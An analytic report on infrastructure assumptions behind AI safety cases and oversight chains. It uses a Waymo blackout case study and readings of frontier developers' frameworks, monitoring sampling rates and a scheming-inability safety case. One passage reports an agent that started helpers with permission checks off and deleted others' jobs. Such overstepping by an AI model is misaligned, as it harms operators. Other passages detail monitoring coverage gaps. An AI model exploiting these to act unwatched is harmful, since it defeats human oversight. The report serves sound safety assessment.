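# Hidden infrastructure assumptions in AI safety cases and risk frameworks

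## What a safety case is and what its safeguards depend on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and military aircraft. AI developers and government institutes have recently begun to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Many of these arguments rely on safeguards. A safeguard is anything the argument relies on to prevent or limit harm, such as a classifier that screens a model's output, a person who reviews what the classifier flags, or a command that shuts the model off.

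A safeguard such as human review depends on the reviewer having a working screen, a network connection and a place on that day's shift. A support is a network, power supply, staff function or vendor service that a safeguard needs in order to work. An infrastructure assumption is the belief that a support will be available, fast enough and large enough when the safeguard needs it. These assumptions are easy to leave out of a safety case because everything is usually working when someone writes it.

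Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace safety cases to the UK nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. This shifted work from the regulator to the operator, which had to argue that its plant met a safety goal set by the regulator. Other British industries followed after their own disasters, including the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion of 1988. Habli and colleagues favour the method but concede that industries have adopted it because it looks sensible, without robust evidence that it works. It can also become mere paperwork, a danger that a British review highlighted after the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006.

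A risk framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing dangerous capabilities and choosing safeguards. It might require certain protections for any model that could help someone build a biological weapon; a safety case would then argue that those protections are good enough on a particular system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their frameworks. It also criticizes AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to deploy, whereas older industries maintain the case from early development until the system retires. This matters particularly for infrastructure because staffing, contracts and hosting all change after release, and a safety case that nobody revises will still describe them as they were at release.

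### How an assumption gets written down, or doesn't

A claim is a statement that the author wants the reader to accept as true. Evidence is the test results, records or analysis that support it. The argument is the series of claims that connects the evidence to the overall conclusion. The context is the setting, limits of use and definitions that fix a claim's meaning.

Authors often draw all this as a tree. The usual notation comes from the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), by the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body. The standard has a separate symbol for an assumption, which it defines as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An assumption attached to a claim applies to everything below that claim in the tree.

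Here is a small tree, with invented figures, for an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text) that approves refunds for an online shop:

- Claim 1: The agent is acceptably safe to handle refund requests at this shop.
  - Context: Refunds go up to $200, and the money leaves 30 minutes after approval.
  - Claim 2: The agent rarely approves a fraudulent request.
    - Evidence: its results on 5,000 past requests.
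  - Claim 3: A reviewer cancels any fraudulent refund before the money leaves.
    - Evidence: a trial in which reviewers caught 97 of 100 planted frauds.
    - Assumption: Whenever the agent is running, a reviewer is on duty and sees each alert within ten minutes.

A sceptical reader can check that last line by asking for the rota, or for a log of how long alerts take to arrive. The assumption is also load-bearing, meaning that if it failed, the safety claim would be false or unsupported.

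Suppose the author had written claim 3 as "All refunds are monitored", cited the same trial and left out the assumption. The tree would be shorter and look stronger. But "monitored" might mean that software logs each refund, that a second model scores it, or that a person looks at it in time to cancel it. The trial supports only the last of these, and only for hours when reviewers are at their desks and alerts are reaching them. The Working Group lists words, including "effective", "normal" and "timely", that mean almost nothing until the author defines them in terms someone could verify, and "monitored" could well be added to that list.

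An assumption can also be overlooked because it is mislabelled. One of the Working Group's examples of bad practice is a tree that records "System has no common mode failures" (no single cause knocks out several parts at once) as context when it should be an assumption. Readers tend to take context as settled description, whereas the assumption symbol marks a statement that nobody has yet supported. Where one system depends on another, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* recommends recording the dependence in the tree, for instance by arguing that System A is safe given that System B is in a certain configuration. In the shop's case, the argument would be that the agent is safe given that the paging service is delivering messages.

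A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats defeaters as claims themselves, and whoever writes the safety case must either refute each one or accept it as remaining risk before the case is finished. Some defeaters rebut a conclusion with evidence for the opposite one, while others undercut it by showing that it doesn't follow from the facts, even though the facts are true. In the Working Group's example of undercutting, a driver travelling at 80 mph is breaking the speed limit unless the road is private.

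Doubts about infrastructure mostly undercut the inference from a safety case's evidence to its conclusion. When the paging service is down, it is still true that reviewers caught 97 of 100 planted frauds in the trial, and repeating the trial would probably give much the same number. But the outage weakens the inference that reviewers will also catch frauds among tonight's refunds.

Writers on safety cases disagree about how strictly to judge that step. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, so that the lower claims, if true, guarantee the upper one, and any extra condition is stated as a separate claim. The Working Group regards safety arguments as generally inductive, with premises that make the conclusion probable, and warns reviewers against chasing "an unattainable deductive argument". The stricter standard has an advantage in finding infrastructure assumptions. "Reviewers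 catch 97 of 100" does not guarantee "before the money leaves", and anyone trying to make the step deductive has to write down that the reviewers are there.

### The chain of protection

Human oversight of a running AI system usually follows a sequence of steps, each with its own dependencies. The AI acts, a monitor detects the action, an alert reaches a person, the person decides whether to stop the AI, and any stop command travels back to it. The monitor is typically software, often a second model.

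| Link | Network | Power | Staff | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI acts | Connection to users and to the tools it operates | Data centre that runs the model | Engineers who maintain its settings and permissions | Company that hosts the model |
| A monitor sees the action | Feed that copies the AI's output to the monitor | Servers that run the monitor | Someone who decides what counts as suspicious | Supplier of the monitoring model |
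| An alert travels | Message queue, office network, mobile signal | Routers and phone masts | Whoever keeps the on-call list up to date | Paging or messaging service |
| A person decides | Access to the records behind the alert | Workstation | Enough trained reviewers on shift | Login provider, staffing agency |
| A stop command arrives | Route from the console to the AI's host | Console and host | Someone with authority to stop the service | Host's control service, which has to accept the command |

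If an AI loses power, it stops acting, and the harm falls on whoever was waiting for an answer. An infrastructure failure is more dangerous when it disables the monitor or alert system but leaves the AI running, because the AI may then keep acting with nobody watching. A company can create this risk without noticing by running the model in a well-equipped data centre but sending the alerts through an office router.

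Habli and colleagues describe such a chain. A neural network on a satellite looks for wildfires in the satellite's images and sends alerts to a ground station, which passes them to the authorities. One safety requirement is that the system identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area of interest. Another is that the emergency services hear of a fire within three hours of its start. Engineers can check the first requirement largely by testing the detector on images. The second also depends on when the satellite passes over, whether the ground station is working and how quickly someone forwards the alert, so testing the detector alone can't show that the system meets it.

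The end of the chain, where an alarm leads to action, needs the same treatment. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) drafts a safety case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, that builds robots to work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent to write their software. The case claims that a confirmed detection of scheming (the AI covertly pursuing a goal the company did not intend) suspends the agent and withdraws its code. The evidence for this claim would come from a live exercise: setting off a real alarm, timing the suspension, checking that the quarantine catches all the code it should, and counting false alarms. That evidence is still "to be gathered", but the specification covers the response to an alarm as well as the detector.

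### Absent, too slow, too small

A support can fail by being unavailable, for example when the network drops, the vendor's service goes down, or nobody is on shift. Organisations tend to plan for these failures because they are hard to miss.

A support can also work but be too slow. For example, a reviewer may read an alert and make the right decision five minutes after the money has left. Barrett and colleagues list as a defeater that an AI may act faster than oversight can respond, even if it is bad at hiding. They rate this defeater as high in severity and leave it unresolved. They also note that code can enter the product before anyone catches a problem with it, and stay there until the quarantine takes effect. A vendor's uptime figure may not help with these delays, because a late message can still count as delivered.

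The support can also be too small for the demand. Suppose a reviewer can clear ten alerts an hour and twelve come in. After five hours, ten alerts are waiting, and the next one to arrive will wait an hour. Nothing has broken, and each decision may be as good as ever, but if the backlog grows for long enough, the decisions will come too late to be useful.

False alarms use up the same capacity as real ones. The second hazard in the wildfire example is an alert for a fire that does not exist, which sends crews to the wrong place and makes them unavailable for a real fire. The requirement limits false alerts to the existing service's average of 52 a month. Demand can also jump just when supports are weakest. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, requests for help from driverless taxis came in faster than remote staff could handle them.

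An outage record shows only when a safeguard was unavailable. Checking whether the safeguard is too slow requires timings over the whole chain. Checking whether it can handle the load requires figures from the busiest hour, which a trial of reviewers' accuracy will not provide.

### Where the system ends

Whether a safety case covers any of these supports depends on where its author draws the system's boundary. Bloomfield and Rushby, whose background is in assuring critical systems such as aircraft flight control, worry that the boundary used in frontier AI assurance is too narrow. They argue that hazards lie in a system's surroundings, so nobody can judge the safety of a component by itself. The US aviation regulator, for example, certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

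They argue that complex systems fail when engineers draw the system boundary around the equipment (in AI, the algorithm) and leave out the people and organisations that deliver the service. For AI sold as a service, they would also include the global infrastructure that runs and updates it. They cite the CrowdStrike crash of July 2024, in which a security company's faulty update disabled Windows computers around the world.

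Bloomfield and Rushby point out that even mundane failures like these use up part of the risk budget. RobotCorp's draft case, for example, requires the probability of unacceptable harm over three months to stay below 1 in 10,000, and allocates half of that to human malice, a quarter to scheming and a quarter to mistakes. The risk of harm from an alert that never arrives has to fit within one of those shares, which leaves less for the other risks in it.

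The concern is an expert judgement carried over from other industries; Bloomfield and Rushby do not go through the frameworks document by document. They also grant that the developer of a general-purpose model often cannot know where customers will use it. A boundary can also be too wide to be useful, since no company can assure the national grid. RobotCorp's case covers the configured model, the checks on its code and the physical limits on the robots. It also lists what it relies on but does not assure, including the model as supplied, the internet and the company's corporate functions. That seems a reasonable boundary, because a reader can see what lies outside it. The problem is a dependency that lies outside the boundary and appears nowhere in the argument. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control as well as broken parts, can help to find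 such dependencies.

The boundary also moves when a developer supplies its model to another company. Barrett and colleagues asked whether RobotCorp could reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind had written for its Gemini 2.5 model. One obstacle was that the case covered use inside Google, where DeepMind could assume a certain quality of oversight. Barrett and colleagues write, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment." They want developers to publish the conditions under which a safety claim holds and the duties those conditions place on the customer, as suppliers of railway and car components already do. They report that frontier developers do not yet provide safety cases of this kind.

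### A hospital's message-sorting agent

The running example in this report is an invented hospital group that uses a hosted AI agent, which runs in a cloud company's data centres rather than on the hospital's own machines. The agent receives 600 patient messages an hour, sorts them by urgency and answers the routine ones itself. A second vendor's model checks this work and flags 5% of the messages, or 30 an hour, for three nurses, each of whom can handle 15 an hour. Both models run in one of the company's cloud regions, a cluster of data centres in a single area. The control that stops the agent is on a console in the hospital. All the figures are illustrative.

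## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025: a safeguard that ran out of staff

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, in some places several at a time. Some of the cars were waiting for answers from human staff, who could not keep up with the requests.

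Most of the detail comes from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the state's driverless taxi services. Waymo (2026) gave its account on 30 January. The city answered two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency prepared with the fire, police and emergency management departments. Waymo was arguing against new rules and the city for them, but their times and figures are mostly consistent.

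### How the afternoon went

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. The assistant advises but does not drive. This confirmation is a safeguard against entering the intersection at the wrong moment, and it depends partly on assistants being available to answer.

The times below come from the two filings, except the start time of the main outage, which comes from the utility PG&E, as reported by Smart Cities Dive.

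| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 1:09 pm | PG&E's main outage begins; it peaks about two hours later |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation and has to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own sites have lost power; over the next five hours, city dispatchers call its hotline 31 times |
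| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual volume |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo car on the way |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time that day |

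Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the Commission defines as stops of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, which the city puts at up to 64, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo added in a blog post three days after the blackout, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

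The 96% figure is less reassuring because it omits how long each car was stopped. A car that drove on after two minutes and one that drove on after an hour both count as resolved. Waymo treats its detailed records of when and where its cars stopped as confidential. At a hearing on 9 January, its representative cited trade secrets and would not give even the number of stops, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. The company released the total three weeks later.

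### The assumption that failed

Waymo told the Commission that its cars wait for remote assistants to deal with their requests, "which usually happens promptly". That is an infrastructure assumption, and "usually" hides the conditions under which it holds. In a form that someone could test, it might read:

*When signals fail across a third of San Francisco with 800 Waymo cars in the area, a remote assistant answers every request for confirmation within two minutes.*

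The two-minute limit comes from the Commission's definition of a stoppage, and Waymo may have a stricter target. An engineer could test the claim by sending the assistants simulated requests at the expected rate and timing their replies. Waymo's account implies that the claim stopped being true at about 5 pm.

Waymo probably once had enough staff to handle the requests. It introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and reports that they worked well in smaller outages. But the fleet had since grown, and this outage was larger. The number of requests depends on how many cars are out and how many dark signals each one meets, so the two increases multiply. A fleet three times as large, in a blackout three times as wide, could send roughly nine times as many requests. Waymo acknowledged the mismatch afterward, writing that it was refining the checks "to match our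 current scale".

Nobody outside Waymo can say how large the shortfall was, because the company did not tell the Commission how many assistants were on duty, how many requests they received or how long the replies took. More staff might not have been enough. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, pointed to poor systems for sorting and assigning requests as another possible cause, since they can make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would produce. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he also noted pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff would have had to free those cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

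### One event, several shortages

The fire that knocked out the traffic signals also strained almost everyone who might have helped. Waymo's own sites lost power. The city's 911 operators took 3,978 calls that day, against an average of 2,785. In the 24 hours from 8 am, the fire department received 801 calls for service, 58% above its average, including some from people stuck in lifts or from alarms that the power cut had set off. In the hospital example, a 58% rise in flagged messages would also be more than the three nurses could clear.

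The hotline that Waymo provides for police, firefighters and paramedics became a bottleneck as well. Dispatchers made 31 calls totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes, and the city believes they spent a large majority of that time on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The same dispatchers were also answering the extra 911 calls. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo directly.

The delays affected medical and fire emergencies. Staff first called the hotline about the blocked ambulance at 5:28 pm, and called again at 5:55 pm to ask when a Waymo team would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late, and the city did not report whether this harmed the patient. The city also messaged driverless-car companies to keep their vehicles away from the Grant Avenue fire, but 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold, trying to get a Waymo car removed.

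Evidence that the blackout also cut the cars' own connections is weaker. Several experts suspected that a loss of mobile service had cut the cars off from remote staff, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Smith raised the same possibility but labelled it speculation. Waymo blames a backlog, which means many requests did get through. A partial loss of coverage could still have slowed some replies, but a total loss would not fit the company's account. The records establish only one communications failure, the one on the hotline.

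On 20 December one fire overloaded the remote assistants, the telephone hotline and the fire service, which a safety case could easily list as three separate layers of protection against a stranded car. This is close to what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly separate protections, although here the three were overloaded rather than disabled.

### Earlier warnings and a clean audit

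The hotline had failed before. On 8 June 2025, during another activation of the city's emergency operations centre, dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

TÜV SÜD, an outside testing and certification company, had recently approved this programme. Waymo (2024) announced in December 2024 that TÜV SÜD had reviewed its work with first responders against industry best practice. A month before the blackout, Waymo (2025) reported that TÜV SÜD had audited both its remote assistance and its safety case programme.

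For remote assistance, the auditors examined training and working practices, watched operations for several days, and confirmed that Waymo followed an industry guide on when to use remote assistants. For the safety case programme, they reviewed policies, interviewed staff, and found that Waymo met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. Waymo's announcement does not mention peak demand or how many requests the assistants could handle at once, though the auditors may have examined this.

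The audit may have been accurate. An auditor can confirm that assistants are well trained without checking how many requests they can handle, or that a company manages its safety case properly without checking whether a particular assumption in it is true. A reviewer who finds such a certificate in a safety case should check which claim it supports. This one supports the claim that the assistants work competently, but it provides little evidence about whether there are enough of them during a blackout.

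Waymo also stressed in the announcement that its cars stay in control at all times and do not rely solely on remote staff. This was consistent with what happened in December, when the software stayed in control and kept the cars stationary.

### Was it a safety failure?

Waymo told the Commission that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issue that the rulemaking needed to address, and that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals correctly. It argued that the count of 1,593 stops did not measure the cars' effect on traffic, because it included stops caused by congestion, other people's erratic driving and ordinary road conditions. The company said it knew of only two cases in which first responders had moved one of its cars, and that it had already found ways to prevent a repeat.

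San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, against six on the previous Saturday, though it conceded that it could not cleanly separate the trouble caused by the cars from that caused by the blackout. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. In seven incidents a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, in one case for 41 minutes. First responders moved cars in at least four incidents, twice Waymo's figure, and the city thought that its busy staff had left many others unrecorded. It considered assigning exact blame less important than preparing for larger fleets and worse emergencies.

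Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in self-driving car safety, blamed an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once (Fortune, 2025). He saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as trouble began, and he asked what would have happened in an earthquake. He argued that regulators would be derelict if they did not now demand proof that Waymo could handle an earthquake (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

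Waymo is right that its stop count is a poor measure of harm, but the city's best evidence, the late ambulance and the time on hold, comes from the city's own records and does not depend on that count. The comparison with the previous Saturday is weaker because it rests on a single day and people may report a stalled robotaxi more readily when everyone is talking about them. Still, a sevenfold rise is hard to explain that way alone.

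Others had foreseen this kind of failure, although a blackout of this size may have been new to Waymo, which called it a "novel challenge". Smith and another law professor, Matthew Wansley, had already called for emergency planning that covered lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants. In late 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended contingency plans for emergencies. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time.

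Koopman's complaint about timing also seems fair, though Waymo has a partial answer. The company reports no notable problems at dark signals in the first few hours, so anyone watching only the queue of requests had little reason to act before 5 pm. But firefighters had moved one of Waymo's cars at about 2:20 pm, its own sites had no power by 3 pm, and dispatchers were calling its hotline from about then. Suspending service was also slow to help, since Waymo still had to get the cars off the streets, and the city's reports peaked in the two hours after the suspension.

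Smith drew a different conclusion about how to classify the cars. The industry's scale of automation puts a car at level 4 if it can reach a safe state without human help, and at level 3 if a person has to be ready to take over. Smith says a car that stops in a live traffic lane to wait for remote help, when a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. If Smith is right, the cars' dependence on remote staff affects what Waymo can claim about them on ordinary days as well as during a blackout.

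### The fixes and what they assume

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so its cars cross dark signals there with fewer requests for confirmation. This reduces the load on the assistants. The fix assumes that someone marks the right area quickly and that the cars receive the update, which needs a working network. It also removes a human check that Waymo had added out of caution, so the safety case now needs evidence that the cars cross safely without it. The 7,000 crossings might provide some, but Waymo has not disclosed how many involved a confirmation. The fix also covers only dark signals, and after an earthquake cars might ask for help with rubble, flooding or closed roads.

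A second change is an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. This assumes that the rise comes early enough to be useful and that someone with the authority to suspend service is watching. On 20 December the rise came at about 5 pm. The alert would probably have gained Waymo less than an hour, and it would have come too late for the fire crew at the substation.

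The company also pointed to its round-the-clock incident managers and the more than 100 specialists they can call on. This assumes that the specialists' phones work and that enough of them are outside the disaster area. Waymo, which had already trained more than 25,000 first responders, also promised to update that training. The training helps firefighters move a stranded car, but it assumes they have time to do so, and they have the least time during a blackout.

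None of these measures commits Waymo to a maximum waiting time or a minimum capacity. In the same filing, the company opposed any response-time standard for customer support, a separate service for passengers, arguing that staffing needs change as fleets grow and cars improve. That is a reasonable objection to requiring a fixed number of staff, but it is less convincing against a limit on waiting time, which a company could meet with more staff or with cars that need help less often.

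### What regulators have decided since

San Francisco asked the Commission to make disaster planning an early priority. The city wanted each company to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult local agencies on it and test it with them in exercises. The Commission has not required any of this so far.

California Public Utilities Commission staff approved a large expansion of Waymo's service on 14 August 2026, in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout as an example of how stalled cars might block its buses and trolleys. The staff ruled this objection out of scope because they could consider only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements. They wrote that safe operation on public roads was a matter for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and that wider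 policy belonged in the rulemaking.

In May the staff had asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its incident teams, operational measures and messages to riders. They found the answer responsive to their request. They published no figure for how many cars Waymo could help at once and did not discuss whether the measures would have been enough in December.

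The rulemaking has not addressed emergency planning either. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal dated 4 September, covers exemptions, permit reinstatement, disclosure of operating areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles. The only issue it defers from this first stage is the transport of unaccompanied minors. The proceeding remains open, so the Commission could still take up emergency planning.

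The DMV took stronger action on a different matter on 17 November 2026, when it banned Waymo's cars from state freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The blackout, by contrast, had stranded cars on city streets.

The legislature has come closest to addressing the problem. According to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, companies have had to maintain a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials since 1 July 2026. Waymo already had such a line in December, but dispatchers had difficulty getting someone to answer it.

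The governor signed a further law, Senate Bill 1246, on 30 September 2026. *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, from San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA), summarizes its main provisions. Companies must send a local technician when emergency officials ask for one and tell cities when an outage affects their vehicles. If a car blocks an emergency vehicle for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician, the company can face a fine of up to $10,000. The ambulance on 20 December was 40 minutes late, so a similar case might well lead to a fine, depending on when officials asked for a technician.

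Earlier versions of the bill dealt with capacity more directly. One would have required at least one remote worker for every three vehicles, or about 277 for the 829 cars in the blackout area. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that such a ratio has no connection to how often cars send requests for help. The objection is sound, because 277 workers would have little to do on most days and might still be too few on the worst day. A later version, summarized by CalMatters, would have required enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that could happen at once. That requirement is closer to the assumption that failed, but it doesn't cover staffing.

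The county authority's summary of the signed law includes neither requirement. It does include a duty to track response times and report them to the state quarterly, starting when the law takes effect in July 2028.

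## Reading published AI safety documents for what they leave unsaid

Waymo's assumption that remote staff would answer promptly came to light because it proved false during a blackout and a regulator then asked for an explanation. Anyone relying on a frontier model has to look for such assumptions before anything fails, often using only the developer's published documents.

A risk framework sets rules for future decisions, while a risk report describes the safeguards a developer is running now. Anthropic publishes both. Its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to describing its monitoring in its risk reports, so someone who reads only the framework will learn little about how the monitoring works. OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* governs its own decisions about severe risks, and OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet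 Californian and European law. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the rules for Google DeepMind's models.

### Looking for the missing subject

A quick way to find omissions is to rewrite passive sentences in the active voice. OpenAI writes in its framework that potential safety incidents "are triaged, investigated, escalated, and remediated as appropriate". An active version would have to name who does each of these things. The framework mentions "response teams" that investigate and contain incidents, and refers to an internal plan for the rest. A reader still can't tell who looks at an alert first or whether that person works at weekends.

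Readers can also check which safeguard a reassuring phrase refers to. OpenAI lists round-the-clock incident response (written as "27/7/365") among its security controls, next to penetration tests and certifications. Google gives "24/7 incident response capabilities" as an example of what its security levels may include. Both passages are mainly about protecting models from thieves and insiders. The same staff may also respond to alerts about a model's behaviour, but neither company commits to that.

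The table applies the same reading to two safeguards from each developer. The supports in the second column are inferences from how such safeguards work.

| Safeguard | Supports it needs | Does the developer state them? | Fallback if a support is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: classifiers that block dangerous biology and chemistry requests | Classifier servers on every route to the model; staff to vet exempt users | Controls on exempt users, yes; routes and servers, not in its table of planned mitigations | None in that table, only a promise to keep protections "equally or more robust" |
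| Anthropic: monitoring of AI agents used inside the company | Logs from every agent; monitoring models; researchers to read what they flag | Yes, with sampling rates and the reviewers' weekly load | Separate controls block some actions outright |
| OpenAI: monitoring after launch | Classifiers; human reviewers; a route for alerts | Names classifiers and human review, without hours or capacity | None stated |
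| OpenAI: response to safety incidents | Staff on call; authority to restrict the model | Names response teams; gives round-the-clock cover only under security | None stated |
| Google: "monitoring and escalation" | A monitor; a message route; someone to receive the alert | No | None stated |
| Google: monitoring of a model's written reasoning in high-risk internal uses | Access to the reasoning; a monitor fast enough to read it | No | None stated |

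OpenAI comes closest to requiring a list of assumptions. When it accepts a model's risks, it documents why, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A shortage of reviewers or the loss of a monitoring service would fit that description, but OpenAI's examples of events that could undermine the justification are further training, riskier uses or integrations, and a serious incident. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and treats an update as unnecessary if their capabilities have not materially changed. A monitoring team could lose half its staff without changing the model's capabilities, so someone at OpenAI would have to recognize that the loss undermines the justification, which is a separate ground for an update.

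Google's assessors may consider the chance of safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". "Circumvented" and "subverted" suggest an opponent, but a power cut can also deactivate a safeguard. The phrase could therefore cover outages, but an assessor who reads it as a list of attacks could leave them out and still comply, particularly since Google says only that the assessment "could take into account" the factors it lists.

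### What a detailed report reveals

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a long appendix on how the company monitors its own use of AI, including a section on limitations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the report, gives the sampling rates. One monitor checks all the extended reasoning from common agent setups. Another checks 25% of the high-impact actions that common coding agents take, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. A further stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers.

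An outsider can use these figures to test the claim that Anthropic monitors its agents. If the 0.2% sample picks each action independently, the monitor has about an 18% chance of checking at least one of an agent's 100 actions. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that by the end of August it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, so coverage is probably better now.

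The same edition includes a case with no monitoring. Anthropic was not logging the AI use of an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions made the agent start helper agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The infrastructure assumption was that every agent on those machines sends its logs to the monitor, and a more accurate monitor would not have made that true.

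### Scores for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. For each of the 780 scores, it gives quotations from the framework, the reasoning behind the score and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

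The part of their standard most relevant to infrastructure pairs two measurements. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model has become, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. Once the risk indicator crosses a threshold, the control indicator has to meet a threshold too, and if it can't, the company should pause. Suppose a model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon, and the matching control threshold is that classifiers block 99% of such requests. Whether this catches an infrastructure failure depends on whether the 99% is measured in a laboratory test or on live requests. If the classifier were offline for an hour every day, a laboratory test would still give 99%, but the share of dangerous live requests blocked would fall to about 95%, assuming those requests arrive evenly and the model keeps answering during that hour.

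Stelling and colleagues also checked whether companies had people who could challenge a decision. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who would make the final decision. Companies also had the most to learn from each other on governance, where their best practices combined would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%.

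The scores measure whether a company has written down a commitment, which may differ from what it does, and they don't measure how good the commitment is. The benchmark comes from an earlier framework by some of the same researchers, at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, so a company with a different but defensible approach could score badly. Anthropic and Google have both revised their frameworks since the study. It is better evidence that written commitments were vague in late 2025 than of any company's position today.

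### An oversight assumption inside a capability argument

A safety case can depend on infrastructure even when it appears to be entirely about the model. The Google DeepMind case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which RobotCorp could not simply reuse, argues that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming. Its reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI (one with goals its developer did not intend) would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning enough knowledge of its own surroundings to exploit them.
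2. Tests show that the model lacks at least one of these.
3. So the model can't cause severe harm in this way.

DeepMind's argument relies on a safeguard that is easy to miss, the company's default oversight. The first step assumes that an AI would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. DeepMind's reason is that people working under default oversight cannot cause such harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding, so an AI under comparable oversight would need the same skill. That oversight requires reviewers and functioning logs and access controls. If the logs stopped, a much clumsier AI might cause serious harm without being caught, and the model's stealth scores would not change.

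*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside team's examination of this case. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. The paper lists affiliations with SaferAI; City St George's, University of London; and the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce. The team used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, which aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then built its own model of the system, worked out how harm could happen, and searched every step for defeaters. It also developed three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against the original conclusion. DeepMind clarified the main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft.

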